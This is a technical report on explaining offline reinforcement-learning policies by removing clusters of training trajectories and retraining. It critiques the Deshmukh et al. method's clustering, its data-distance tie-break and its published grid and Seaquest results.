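# Explaining a learned policy by retraining it without part of its data

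## What removing data and retraining can explain

Training-data attribution explains a machine-learning model's behaviour through the examples the model learned from. The simplest way to do this is to remove some examples, retrain by the same procedure, and check whether the behaviour changes. Statisticians have done this with regression models since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to classifiers. The method is newer in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards how to act, and there it is used to explain a choice of action.

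In a small navigation task, an agent moves up, down, left or right across a grid, one cell at a time. Some cells are goals and others are lava. The *state* is the cell where the agent stands. A *policy* is a rule, here usually a neural network, that gives an action for each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards recorded during one walk. The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state onward, so a cell beside the goal has a high value, and part of that value carries over to a cell one step further away.

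In *offline reinforcement learning*, the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and tries nothing out during training. *TrajDeleter* (2024), a paper on making trained agents forget chosen trajectories, gives the example of an online agent that proposes treatments, observes the results and adjusts its policy, whereas an offline agent has only the records. Removing data is simpler with a fixed dataset because the remaining trajectories don't change. An agent that gathers its own experience would gather different data after a removal. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) uses this difference to sort attribution methods.

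Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, trained a grid policy offline on 60 trajectories, and the policy moves right in cell (1,1). Their method retrains the policy without one group of similar trajectories at a time, and it attributes that move to three trajectories. One passes through (1,1), and the other two run elsewhere on the grid. Moving right is worthwhile only if the next cell leads somewhere good, and the value of that cell may come from trajectories that never passed through (1,1). A search for trajectories that resemble the current situation would miss these two.

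### The removal effect

The method is meant to determine whether the policy would still take action *a* in state *s* if group *G* had not been in its training data.

Training is partly random, so the question has no plain yes-or-no answer. The network's initial weights and the order of the data are both random, so two runs on the same data can produce policies that disagree at *s*. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a training run as one draw from a distribution over possible models. The dataset determines the distribution but not which model a given run produces. On this view, we should measure how removing data shifts the distribution.

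Let $p_D(a\mid s)$ be the share of training runs on data $D$ that end in a policy choosing $a$ at $s$, and let $D\setminus G$ be the same data without the group. The *removal effect* of $G$ on $a$ at $s$ is

$$p_D(a\mid s)\;-\;p_{D\setminus G}(a\mid s).$$

Suppose that 90 of 100 policies trained on everything move right in cell (1,1), but only 30 of 100 policies trained without a group of walks to the nearest goal do so. The removal effect of that group on "right" is 0.6. A negative effect means that the group made the action less likely. Recordings of falls into lava would typically have a negative effect on the step that leads there and a positive effect on the steps that avoid it. Since the shares of all actions at a state add up to one, the effects on them add up to zero.

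Mlodozeniec and colleagues define a family of such measures, one for each way of comparing two distributions. The removal effect corresponds to their "mean influence", applied to a yes-or-no measurement of whether a run chose *a*. The share of runs that chose *a* fully describes the distribution of that measurement. For continuous actions, such as the joint torques of a walking robot, comparing averages can miss a change in spread. In their small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions scatter widely. Similarly, a group of trajectories could keep a torque consistent from run to run while hardly affecting its mean.

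Work on classifiers already averages over a few runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) starts its test with 100 items that networks trained from five random seeds all classify correctly. It counts an item as changed only if networks retrained without the suspected examples get it wrong on average over three seeds.

Most published methods for policies compare fewer training runs. Deshmukh and colleagues train one original policy on all the data and one retrained policy for each group, and compare their actions. If the numbers above hold, the runs are independent, and the original policy moves right, this comparison will miss a group with a removal effect of 0.6 in three cases out of ten, because 30 per cent of the policies retrained without that group still move right. A group with no effect will appear to change the action in one case out of ten.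 With ten such groups, the chance that at least one appears to change the action is about 65 per cent. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, found the same problem with gradient-based scores for a language model under online reinforcement learning. Once he had controlled for the fluency of the text, the scores for individual training samples changed from seed to seed, and he concludes that a single run is not enough evidence.

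### Why groups and not single trajectories

If the data contain twenty similar walks to the same goal, removing any one of them will have an effect near zero, because the policy learns much the same thing from the other nineteen. Yet removing all twenty may cause the policy to head somewhere else entirely. The effect of removing a group is therefore not the sum of the effects of removing each member, and even a complete list of single removals would not show how much the policy depends on the twenty walks as a group.

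Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture 20* (2015), on regression, warns that when several outliers lie close together, deleting one may barely change the model, while deleting them all may change it a lot. It also notes that the number of possible groups makes them hard to test. Sixty trajectories contain about 75 billion groups of ten, and in deep learning each trial requires a training run, or several if the aim is to estimate a share.

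Deshmukh and colleagues would ideally explain an action by finding the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes it, but they concede that this search is infeasible for all but a few small problems. They therefore group trajectories by similar behaviour and remove whole clusters, which reduces the number of retrained policies on the grid to ten. *TREX* (2026), which explains policies with several objectives, uses trajectories as the basic unit because such an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences, whereas a classifier's training examples are independent data points.

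Grouping trajectories makes the explanation less specific. The three trajectories given to explain the move in cell (1,1) come from a cluster, and Deshmukh and colleagues picked them by matching their context to the state and action in question. The retraining tested the cluster as a whole, so it gives no separate evidence about any one of the three. The two distant walks may be included only because of the other trajectories in their cluster.

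### From regression diagnostics to policies

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, gave the classic form of leave-one-out analysis. Delete the *i*-th data point, fit the regression again, and measure how far the estimated coefficients have moved, relative to their statistical uncertainty. For a model with $p$ coefficients his measure is

$$D_i=\frac{(\hat\beta_{(-i)}-\hat\beta)^{\top}X^{\top}X\,(\hat\beta_{(-i)}-\hat\beta)}{p\,s^2}=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1-v_i}.$$

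Here $X$ is the matrix of predictors, $\hat\beta$ and $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ are the estimates with and without the point, and $s^2$ is the estimated error variance. On the right, $t_i$ is the point's residual divided by its standard error, and $v_i$ is its leverage, which grows as the point's predictors move away from the rest. Everything on the right comes from the fit to the full data, so linear regression gives the exact result of all *n* deletions without refitting.

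Cook's first example shows that deleting data can reveal influence that other measures miss. In a set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the model fitted 1956 worst, but removing that year hardly changed the estimates. Removing 1951 changed them most, although that year had neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage. Cook notes that it was the first full year of the Korean War. A training example can likewise have a large effect on a learned policy without looking unusual.

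Neural networks have no such exact shortcut. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked Cook's question about modern classifiers, namely how a prediction would change if a given training point had been absent. They judged retraining for every point too slow, so they estimated the change from gradients. Much of the later literature also estimates the change rather than retraining. For instance, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses influence functions to trace robots' successes and failures to the demonstrations they learned from.

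In reinforcement learning, data removal was first used to check evaluations. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) studied estimates of a policy's performance made from data the policy did not produce. They looked for the recorded steps whose removal would change the estimate most and proposed showing these to experts, using medical simulations and intensive-care records as test cases. Deshmukh and colleagues used removal to explain a policy's actions, in a 2022 workshop paper, *Trajectory-based Explainability Framework for Offline RL*, and in a 2023 ICLR version that added a human study. They describe their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first study of explanation by data attribution in reinforcement learning. Given the earlier work by Gottesman and colleagues, that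 claim holds only for explaining a policy's actions.

*D'BEAST* (2026), which traces the decisions of driving agents to bad experiences in their logs, discusses both works alongside the gradient-based methods and notes that, of those it lists, only Deshmukh and colleagues retrain. Removing a whole trajectory, as they do, removes the situation along with the reward. *D'BEAST* replays a fixed training log exactly and can remove either a whole update or only the penalty within it. This separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of encountering the situation.

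This report compares removing data and retraining with two other kinds of explanation. A saliency map scores each part of the current input, such as each region of a game screen, by how strongly the policy's output depends on it. A gradient-based data estimate predicts, without retraining, how the trained model would change if some examples had slightly less weight in training.

### Explaining a network and explaining a training procedure

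An explanation is *faithful* if it agrees with what actually produced the action. Whether it looks right to people is usually called *plausibility*. Deshmukh and colleagues asked ten people who knew the grid task well to pick the trajectories that best explained a move. Where these choices differed from the method's, the researchers concluded that people had failed to identify the real factors. That conclusion assumes that the method had identified them. A study of this kind can measure plausibility, but it cannot provide evidence of faithfulness.

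An explanation can be faithful to the trained network, with its particular weights, or to the training procedure, which would have produced a different network from the same data with another seed. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that retraining explains the procedure, because it measures what an example contributes when the algorithm runs from the start. Someone who has only the finished weights cannot measure this contribution. For that case, they measure the model's sensitivity to the example instead, by training the finished model a little further with and without the example and comparing the results.

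In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the initial weights and the order of the data, which makes training deterministic, and ask how a specific model would have turned out if trained on different data. Any difference between the two outcomes is then due to the data. They point out that without this step, part of the variation between models comes from chance, and no method can attribute that part to training examples.

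The removal effect, averaged over seeds, can be zero even when removing the data changes the action of every individual policy. For example, if two routes from a cell to the goal are equally good, half of all runs may go right and half down. If removing a group of trajectories switches the action for every seed, the shares stay the same and the removal effect is zero. The removal effect is the right measure for a statement about the training procedure, but it may not show how the removal affects a particular network. In this example, the seed is as much a part of the explanation for that network's action as any trajectory.

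The comparison that Deshmukh and colleagues make doesn't quite fit either a question about the single network or one about the training procedure. They give each retrained policy the same initial weights as the original, which suits a question about the single network. But removing data generally also changes which experiences are grouped together at each training step, so some of the difference between the two policies can still come from the changed order. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by keeping the schedule the same and giving the deleted examples a weight of zero. For a question about the procedure, Deshmukh and colleagues' comparison provides only one sample, because it uses a single pair of runs.

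Whether to explain the training procedure or a particular network depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer deciding which recordings to drop before the next training run needs to understand the procedure, because the next policy will come from a new run. After an accident, investigators need to understand the network that was in control, and an average over other networks helps explain it only to the extent that training runs agree.

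## Dividing the training data into behaviour clusters

A *behaviour cluster* is a group of trajectories, or of shorter pieces cut from them, that we treat as similar and remove together from the training data before retraining the policy. Deshmukh and colleagues form these clusters automatically, using a neural network to turn each trajectory into a vector and a standard clustering algorithm to group the vectors.

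### Encoding and grouping the trajectories

A trajectory of $T$ steps contains $T$ observations, $T$ actions and $T$ rewards. A *sequence encoder*, which is a network trained to predict parts of such sequences, reads these $3T$ items and returns one vector for each, called an output token. The average of the tokens is the trajectory's *embedding*:

$$t=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(e^{o}_{k}+e^{a}_{k}+e^{r}_{k}\right),$$

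where $e^{o}_{k}$, $e^{a}_{k}$ and $e^{r}_{k}$ are the tokens for the observation, action and reward at step $k$. The averaging comes from language processing, where the mean of the word vectors serves as a vector for the whole sentence. It makes long and short trajectories comparable, but it also dilutes brief events. In a 30-step piece of a game, each step supplies three of the 90 tokens. A fatal collision in the last step may matter more for learning than everything before it, yet it has only a thirtieth of the weight.

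Deshmukh and colleagues applied this to the grid and two larger tasks. Seaquest is an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots at enemies and surfaces for oxygen. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that runs by applying torques to its joints.

| Task | Recorded trajectories | Unit of clustering | Encoder | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 60 | whole trajectory | LSTM | 10 |
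| Seaquest | 717 | 30-step piece | decision transformer | 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 25-step piece | trajectory transformer | 10 |

The LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, was trained on the grid data for the study. The other two encoders, a decision transformer and a trajectory transformer, were publicly available and already trained. A decision transformer predicts the next action from the recent past and a target for the total reward, while a trajectory transformer predicts the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. None of the three is the policy whose actions the method explains, so two trajectories count as similar if a separate network represents them similarly. *TREX* instead takes its tokens from the network it explains, which at least ties similarity to how that agent represents its situation.

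The grouping algorithm, X-means, extends k-means. K-means starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these steps until the assignments settle. X-means also tries splitting clusters in two and keeps a split when the better fit outweighs a penalty for the extra cluster. Deshmukh and colleagues chose it because it finds the number of clusters itself, which they say lets them identify all possible patterns in the data. That claim is too strong, because the number still depends on the penalty and on the algorithm's tendency to favour compact, round clusters, neither of which is related to how a policy learns. They also chose the lengths of the pieces partly by the quality of the resulting clusters.

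The clusters for the larger tasks are very big. In their reimplementation for *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) cut the 717 Seaquest trajectories into about 24,000 pieces, or roughly 33 per trajectory. With eight clusters, each cluster has an average of about 3,000 pieces.

Clusters of embeddings may not correspond to different behaviours. In *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and Du (2025) clustered four robot datasets that each mix trajectories from a mediocre policy with trajectories from an expert. They scored each clustering by the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the policy that produced each trajectory, which is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the policy and 1 if they match it exactly. K-means on the embeddings of an autoencoder,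 a network that compresses each trajectory and then reconstructs it, scored 0.01 or less on all four datasets. For HalfCheetah, grouping the trajectories by total reward alone scored 0.97, so k-means on the embeddings failed to separate two policies that were easy to tell apart. The autoencoder is not one of the encoders in the table, and Deshmukh and colleagues were not trying to recover source policies, but the result is a reason to check that nearby embeddings mean similar behaviour rather than assume it.

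### Segmenting by codes and transitions

*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) objects that a trajectory often contains several behaviours, so an explanation that names the whole trajectory is too coarse. The objection applies fully to the grid, but less to Seaquest and HalfCheetah, where Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut the trajectories into pieces. Rishav and colleagues go further and assign each step to a behaviour.

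The first stage uses a *vector-quantised autoencoder*. Its encoder reads a sequence of states and actions, without the rewards, and produces a vector for each step. The network replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook, and a decoder predicts the following states from the chosen codes. The codebook has 16 entries for a small grid with lava and two goals, and 128 each for HalfCheetah and Seaquest. Since each vector also reflects earlier inputs, small differences in the past can give the same behaviour different codes, so a second stage merges codes into behaviours.

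This stage treats the codes as nodes of a graph. The weight of the connection from code $c_i$ to code $c_j$ is

$$w_{ij}=\mathrm{Count}(c_i\to c_j)+\lambda\,\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert_2^2,$$

where the count is the normalised frequency with which $c_j$ follows $c_i$ in the data, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Adding the two directions gives a similarity $S_{ij}=w_{ij}+w_{ji}$. Spectral clustering then forms the Laplacian matrix $L=D-S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. It takes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues as coordinates for the codes and runs k-means on those coordinates. The largest gap between successive eigenvalues determines the number of clusters.

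Rishav and colleagues write that the distance term ensures that codes with similar representations end up together. As printed, the formula does the opposite. For any assignment of coordinates $f_i$ to the codes,

$$f^{\top}Lf=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2,$$

and the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues keep this sum small. A pair with a large $S_{ij}$ must therefore get similar coordinates. But the squared distance is largest for the codes that differ most, so adding it to the similarity pulls unlike codes together.

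Suppose codes A and B are nearly identical, with a squared distance of 0.01, while C lies at a squared distance of 4 from both, and none of the three ever follows another. With $\lambda=0.4$, the similarity of A and B is 0.008, and that of either with C is 3.2. If the algorithm must split the three codes into two clusters, it separates A from B and puts C with one of them. A term that decreases with distance, such as $\exp(-\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, would group nearby codes together, as intended. The formula may be a misprint of what the software computes. If the software does use this formula, any sensible grouping comes from the transition counts, despite the distance term.

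The clusters they report look sensible, with labels such as "crossing lava" and "filling oxygen", but this is weak evidence for the method because they tuned $\lambda$ to get clusters that people could interpret. In the small grid, they also merged 16 codes into 12 clusters, so at least eight clusters consist of a single code. The graph therefore contributed little there, and the labels mostly reflect the quality of the codebook.

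Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that using transition counts can merge two distinct behaviours if transitions between them are frequent. A submarine that regularly fires and then turns could end up with one cluster for both, because the counts measure how often one follows the other, not how similar they are.

### What the clusters settle in advance

With ten clusters, the method can test only ten removals. If the trajectories that matter for an action are spread over several clusters, no single removal takes them all out, and the method can still attribute the action to only one of the ten.

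If the algorithm splits a behaviour across two clusters, the policy can still learn it when either one is removed. Suppose one Seaquest cluster contains pieces in which the submarine surfaces from the left half of the screen, and another contains pieces in which it surfaces from the right half. A policy retrained without one of these clusters may still learn to surface from the other. Both removal effects would then be near zero, even though the policy needs at least one of the clusters to learn to surface. Such splits are probably common. Of the ten Seaquest clusters that Rishav and colleagues list, three have the same label, "exploration variety".

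A cluster can also contain behaviours with opposite effects on the policy. Walks that end in lava and walks that reach a nearby goal may share most of their steps and so have similar embeddings. Removing them together could leave an action unchanged because the two effects cancel, even if removing either kind alone would change it.

There may be no single correct grouping. Hu and colleagues consider an idealised case in which each trajectory comes from one of several deterministic policies. Two trajectories conflict if they take different actions in the same state, because one deterministic policy could not have produced both. Any grouping without conflicts inside a cluster is consistent with the data, and there can be many such groupings, since two trajectories that never visit the same state can go in the same cluster or in different ones. An explanation that names a cluster therefore depends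 on which of several equally well-fitting groupings was used, and X-means can return different clusters when it starts from different centres. A simple check is to repeat the grouping and see whether the trajectories named to explain an action stay the same.

### Cluster size

Removing half the data will probably change a policy more than removing a twentieth, whatever the two groups contain. The policy has fewer examples to learn from and must extrapolate in more states. A large cluster can therefore appear important merely because it is large. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report the sizes of their clusters, so readers cannot tell how much of each change came from size.

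*TREX* has a related difficulty with a simulated four-legged robot that is rewarded for distance in two directions. When the policy was retrained without one of the clusters, it covered less distance in both. *TREX* acknowledges that this could mean either that the cluster was important for both objectives or that the remaining data were too poor. It chooses the first explanation, based on videos in which the robot moved diagonally at speed. That is plausible, but the videos do not show how much a policy would lose if it were retrained without an equally large set of other pieces.

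Retraining without a random set $R$ of the same size would measure this loss. In the notation of the removal effect, the part that belongs to the content of cluster $G$ is

$$\bigl(p_D-p_{D\setminus G}\bigr)-\bigl(p_D-p_{D\setminus R}\bigr)=p_{D\setminus R}-p_{D\setminus G},$$

averaged over several random sets. Suppose 90 per cent of policies trained on everything move right, 50 per cent do so without the cluster, and 60 per cent do so without a random set of the same size. The removal effect is 0.4, but 0.3 of that would have appeared with almost any removal as large. The sets should match in the number of steps, because trajectories differ in length. The control matters more with algorithms that produce uneven clusters. One of these is DBSCAN, which groups densely packed points and which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried in place of X-means.

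### Names given afterwards

The clustering algorithm returns numbered groups. People look at some members of each group and choose a name such as "filling oxygen", "submarine bursts" or "falling into lava". Retraining tests the effect of removing the group, so the claim that the submarine turned left because of its experience with filling oxygen also depends on whether the name describes the group accurately.

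*TREX* describes each cluster from the pieces closest to its centre, which may not represent the whole cluster. In one setting for the four-legged robot, these pieces show it standing still, and removing the cluster made little difference, which seems consistent with that description. However, a plot of the cluster shows two or more separate clumps of points. The centre is an average over the clumps, so it may lie close to only one of them, or between them where there are few pieces. "Standing still" may therefore describe a minority of the pieces removed.

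Even a correct cluster name describes only one of the properties that the members share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, with 60 grid trajectories, all members of a cluster had the same length, but this pattern disappeared with 250 trajectories. In the smaller dataset, the trajectories in a cluster called "falling into lava" therefore also shared a length, and removing the cluster cannot show which property mattered.

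A cluster's name can be checked by measurement. For the grid, Abdel Sadek and colleagues detected falls into lava from the reward of −1 and accepted the name for a cluster if more than 90 per cent of its trajectories contained a fall. Their attempt to do the same for Seaquest was less successful. The share of all falls that lie inside the cluster is just as important. If every trajectory in a cluster ends in lava but the cluster contains only a third of the falls, removing it leaves the other two thirds in the data.

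Interpretation can also influence the clusters themselves, as it did when Rishav and colleagues tuned $\lambda$. They label one cluster in their small grid "stuck at obstacle/wall" but admit elsewhere that its meaning is hard to verify visually.

### Gaps in an episode

Smaller pieces make explanations more specific, but they also interfere with learning. For Seaquest and HalfCheetah, Deshmukh and colleagues trained policies with versions of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns values. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, by fitting it, apart from a term that encourages varied actions, to

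$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ the policy's action there, and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below one. The estimate for each step depends on the estimate for the next, so a reward late in an episode affects the estimates for early actions through a chain of recorded steps.

Suppose we remove steps 61 to 90 of an episode. The record of step 60 still leads to the state at step 61, but no remaining record in this episode starts there, so the network has to estimate the value of that state from similar states elsewhere. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 74 per cent of an error in that value carries back to the estimate 30 steps earlier, and about 55 per cent to the estimate for the first step of the episode, 60 steps earlier. The removed steps may show only the submarine moving left. But if a large reward followed them, removing them cuts the earlier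 steps off from that reward, and the method will attribute the resulting change to "moving left".

The damage from a gap in a trajectory depends on whether other data can bridge it. On a small grid, many trajectories pass through the same cell, so values can propagate along another one. Deshmukh and colleagues also remove whole trajectories there, which leaves no gaps in the rest. Game screens rarely repeat exactly, so in Seaquest bridging a gap depends on how well the network generalises.

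The retrained policy also depends heavily on how the software handles the last step before a gap. If the software treats that step as the end of the game, it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. If it keeps the next state, the step's value depends on the guess described above. If it drops the step, the gap grows by one. Deshmukh and colleagues do not say which option they used. Retraining on the full dataset, cut at the same points but with nothing removed, would show how much the cuts alone change the policy.

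*TREX* largely avoids this problem because it retrains decision transformers, which imitate recorded actions given a target reward and don't estimate the value of one step from that of the next. If the software computes each step's future reward before dividing the data, every piece keeps those values. However, the 20-step pieces in *TREX* share five steps with each neighbour, so removing a piece but keeping both neighbours can leave half of its steps in the training data.

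### Grouping by known source

The data often come already labelled with the policy, person, task or site that produced them. A hospital's treatment records can be grouped by clinic, and a robot's demonstrations by operator. If people scored the recordings to provide the rewards, the data can be grouped by scorer. Using these labels requires no encoder and no choice of the number of clusters, and it fixes the groups before anyone has seen a result. The name of a group is correct as long as the records are, and whole episodes usually stay together. Removing a group also matches a change a developer might make, such as dropping one operator's demonstrations.

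Missing labels can sometimes be recovered. Hu and colleagues start with a random grouping and train one imitation policy on each group. They then move each trajectory to the group whose policy is most likely to have chosen its actions, and repeat both steps until no trajectory changes group. On the four robot datasets where the autoencoder's clusters scored almost zero, this method scored between 0.92 and 0.99. It scored only 0.02 on a set of generated grid maps, partly because two of the source policies often took nearly identical paths. Assigning such a path to the wrong policy is less serious, since a learner gets much the same from either source.

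Groups based on source can still differ greatly in size and overlap in content. One clinic may supply half the records, and two operators may demonstrate the same movement, so that removing either operator's recordings changes nothing. A source can also contain many behaviours. If a policy acts differently when retrained without one operator's recordings, finding out which movements caused the change requires dividing those recordings further.

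## Retraining without a cluster and choosing which cluster explains an action

To explain an action, Deshmukh and colleagues look for the clusters whose removal changes it most. If several tie, they choose the one whose removal alters the training data least. The explanation depends heavily on how they measure these two changes, which the published description only partly specifies.

### Training the retrained policies

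The *complementary dataset* of a cluster $c_j$ is the full training data minus $c_j$. The *retrained policy* $\pi_j$ is trained on this dataset with the same algorithm, initial weights, optimiser and other settings as the *original policy* $\pi_{\text{orig}}$. The same retrained policies are used to explain the action in every state of interest.

Even with identical settings, a smaller dataset forces a choice about how long to train. If the cluster contains a tenth of the data, training for the same number of updates uses each remaining step about 11 per cent more often. The alternative is to keep the number of passes through the data the same, which gives the retrained policy a tenth fewer updates. For Seaquest and HalfCheetah, Deshmukh and colleagues trained until performance stopped improving, so two policies may also differ because one trained for longer.

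To save computation, *TREX* uses simpler models for both the original and the retrained policies. The comparison between them is still fair, but it explains the simpler model's behavior. The explanation applies to the expert agent only as far as the simpler model behaves like it.

### The attribution rule

For a state $s$, the rule has four steps:

1. Record the action of the original policy and the action of each retrained policy.
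2. Compute the distance $\delta$ between each retrained policy's action and the original action.
3. Keep the clusters for which this distance is greatest.
4. If more than one remains, choose the cluster whose complementary dataset is closest to the full data.

In symbols,

$$K=\arg\max_j\,\delta\bigl(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s),\pi_j(s)\bigr),\qquad c_{\text{final}}=\arg\min_{k\in K}\,W(\bar d_{\text{orig}},\bar d_k),$$

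where $K$ contains every cluster that reaches the maximum, $\bar d_{\text{orig}}$ and $\bar d_k$ are vectors that summarise the full and the complementary data, and $W$ is the *data distance* between them. In a replication, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, add a ranking of the trajectories within the chosen cluster.

The fourth step replaces the infeasible search for the smallest set of trajectories. If removing either of two clusters changes the action, the one whose removal alters the data less is the more specific explanation. With discrete actions, the simplest choice of $\delta$ is 0 for the same action and 1 for a different one. All removals that change the action then have the same $\delta$, so the cluster with the smallest data distance is chosen.

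### What the data distance measures

To summarise a dataset, Deshmukh and colleagues add up the embeddings $t_i$ of its trajectories, divide by a constant $M$, and apply a softmax across the features:

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i,\qquad \bar d_m=\frac{\exp(\bar s_m/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\bar s_k/\tau)}.$$

The sum makes the result independent of the order of the trajectories. The softmax turns the sum into positive numbers that add up to one, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest features dominate.

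Removing cluster $c_j$ reduces $\bar s$ by the sum of the cluster's embeddings divided by $M$. A larger cluster therefore tends to have a larger data distance, but not always, because a softmax does not change when every feature falls by the same amount. In an example with ten trajectories, two features, $M=10$ and $\tau=1$, six trajectories have the embedding (1, 1), three have (3, 0), and one has (0, 3). The full data have $\bar s=(1.5,\,0.9)$ and a summary vector of about (0.65, 0.35). Removing the six trajectories lowers both features by 0.6 and leaves the summary vector unchanged. Removing the single trajectory changes it to about (0.71, 0.29). The rule would therefore select the six trajectories over the one, because removing them gives a data distance of zero.

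The distance $W$ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a formula for distributions on a line. Applied directly to the summary vectors, it gives

$$W(\bar d,\bar d')=\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{k\le m}(\bar d_k-\bar d'_k)\Bigr|.$$

On this reading, moving 0.1 of the total from the first feature to the second gives a distance of 0.1, while moving it to the tenth gives 0.9. But the order of the features in a neural network's embedding is arbitrary, and numbering them differently could change which cluster is closest. Using half the sum of the absolute differences would avoid this problem. Counting the steps removed would be simpler and would directly measure how much data an explanation involves.

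The data distance also doesn't depend on the state or the policy. Each cluster has one data distance, computed from the data and the encoder alone, so every tie between the same clusters has the same winner. Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method's reliability on Seaquest by training a second set of policies with another algorithm, discrete BCQ. The rule chose the clusters with similar frequency for both sets, which they took as evidence that the method gives consistent insights across algorithms. But both sets share the same data distances, so some agreement would appear even if the policies had little in common.

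### The grid results

The table gives the grid results of Deshmukh and colleagues, with the share of changed actions converted to a number of cells. The published shares match whole numbers of cells on a 7×7 grid. The action-value difference is the average value lost, by the original policy's estimates, when the retrained policy's action replaces the original one. The rule does not use this difference.

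| Cluster removed | Cells with a changed action (of 49) | Action-value difference | Data distance | Share of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.0012 | 1.0000 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0163 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.0289 | 0.0034 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0710 | 0.0111 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.0322 | 0.0042 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0393 | 0.0058 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0203 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0120 | 0.0006 | 0 |
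| 8 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.0234 | 0.1745 | 0 |

Suppose that removing cluster 2, 4 or 9 changes the action in some cell, but removing any other cluster does not. If all changes of action count equally, these three clusters tie, and the rule chooses cluster 2 because its data distance of 0.0034 is the smallest of the three. Cluster 6 has the smallest data distance of all, so the rule chooses it in each of the six cells where removing it changes the action, which gives it half of all attributions.

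Removing cluster 9 changes the action in seven cells, as many as any removal, yet the rule never chooses it as an explanation. Its data distance is about 350 times that of cluster 6, so the rule can choose it only in a cell where no other removal, except possibly that of cluster 0, changes the action. Deshmukh and colleagues label this cluster "falling into lava" and write that clusters about reaching goals and avoiding lava had the most significant effect on the policy. Other clusters may also contain falls, and Deshmukh and colleagues do explain a move down in cell (3,5) by a trajectory that leads to lava, but the rule never chooses the cluster they present as the example of this behaviour. The large data distance could mean that the cluster has many trajectories or that their embeddings are very uneven across features, and neither would show that the falls mattered less to the policy.

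The attribution shares fit eight states, with three attributed to cluster 3, one to cluster 4 and four to cluster 6. They cannot come from all 49 cells, because an eighth of 49 is not a whole number. If each state is a different cell, eight is the only number that fits the rule. The next possibility, 16 states, would require six attributions to cluster 3, but removing that cluster changes the action in only five cells.

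Eight states are too few to rank ten clusters. Cluster 2 receives no attributions in those states, even though removing it changes the policy in seven cells and its data distance is smaller than that of clusters 3 and 4. It would be chosen as the explanation in any cell where its removal changes the policy and the removals of clusters 6, 7 and 8 do not. Over the whole grid, it could therefore receive up to seven attributions, more than cluster 3 could.

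### When no removal changes the action

The ten removals change 40 cells in total, counting a cell once for each removal that changes it. So at least nine of the 49 cells keep their action under every removal, and more do if some removals change the same cell. Some of these cells may be walls, goals or lava, where the agent has no move to choose.

In such a cell, every action distance is zero, so all ten clusters tie for the maximum, and the fourth step chooses cluster 6 because it has the smallest data distance. The published algorithm therefore attributes the action to a cluster whose removal leaves the action unchanged. It has no step for this case, though the software may handle it separately. Some of cluster 6's four attributions could have arisen this way, and the published figures do not rule it out.

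It would be better to report that no single cluster explains the action. The policy may be able to learn the same move from any of several clusters, which a further test could check by removing two clusters at once. Naming cluster 6 would hide that possibility and suggest a dependence that the retraining did not find.

### How far apart two discrete actions are

On Seaquest, the published attribution shares don't fit a distance that is 1 when the retrained policy chooses a different action and 0 when it chooses the same one. The policy retrained without cluster 5 chooses a different action in 93 per cent of states, so cluster 5 would tie for the maximum distance in all of those states. It would win every tie because it has the smallest data distance of the eight clusters. The published shares are consistent with a total of 124 states, so if these states are typical, cluster 5 should receive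 about 115 attributions, but it receives 39.

The game Breakout shows the same mismatch. The cluster with the smallest data distance should be chosen as the explanation in at least two thirds of the states, but it receives 13 of 42 attributions.

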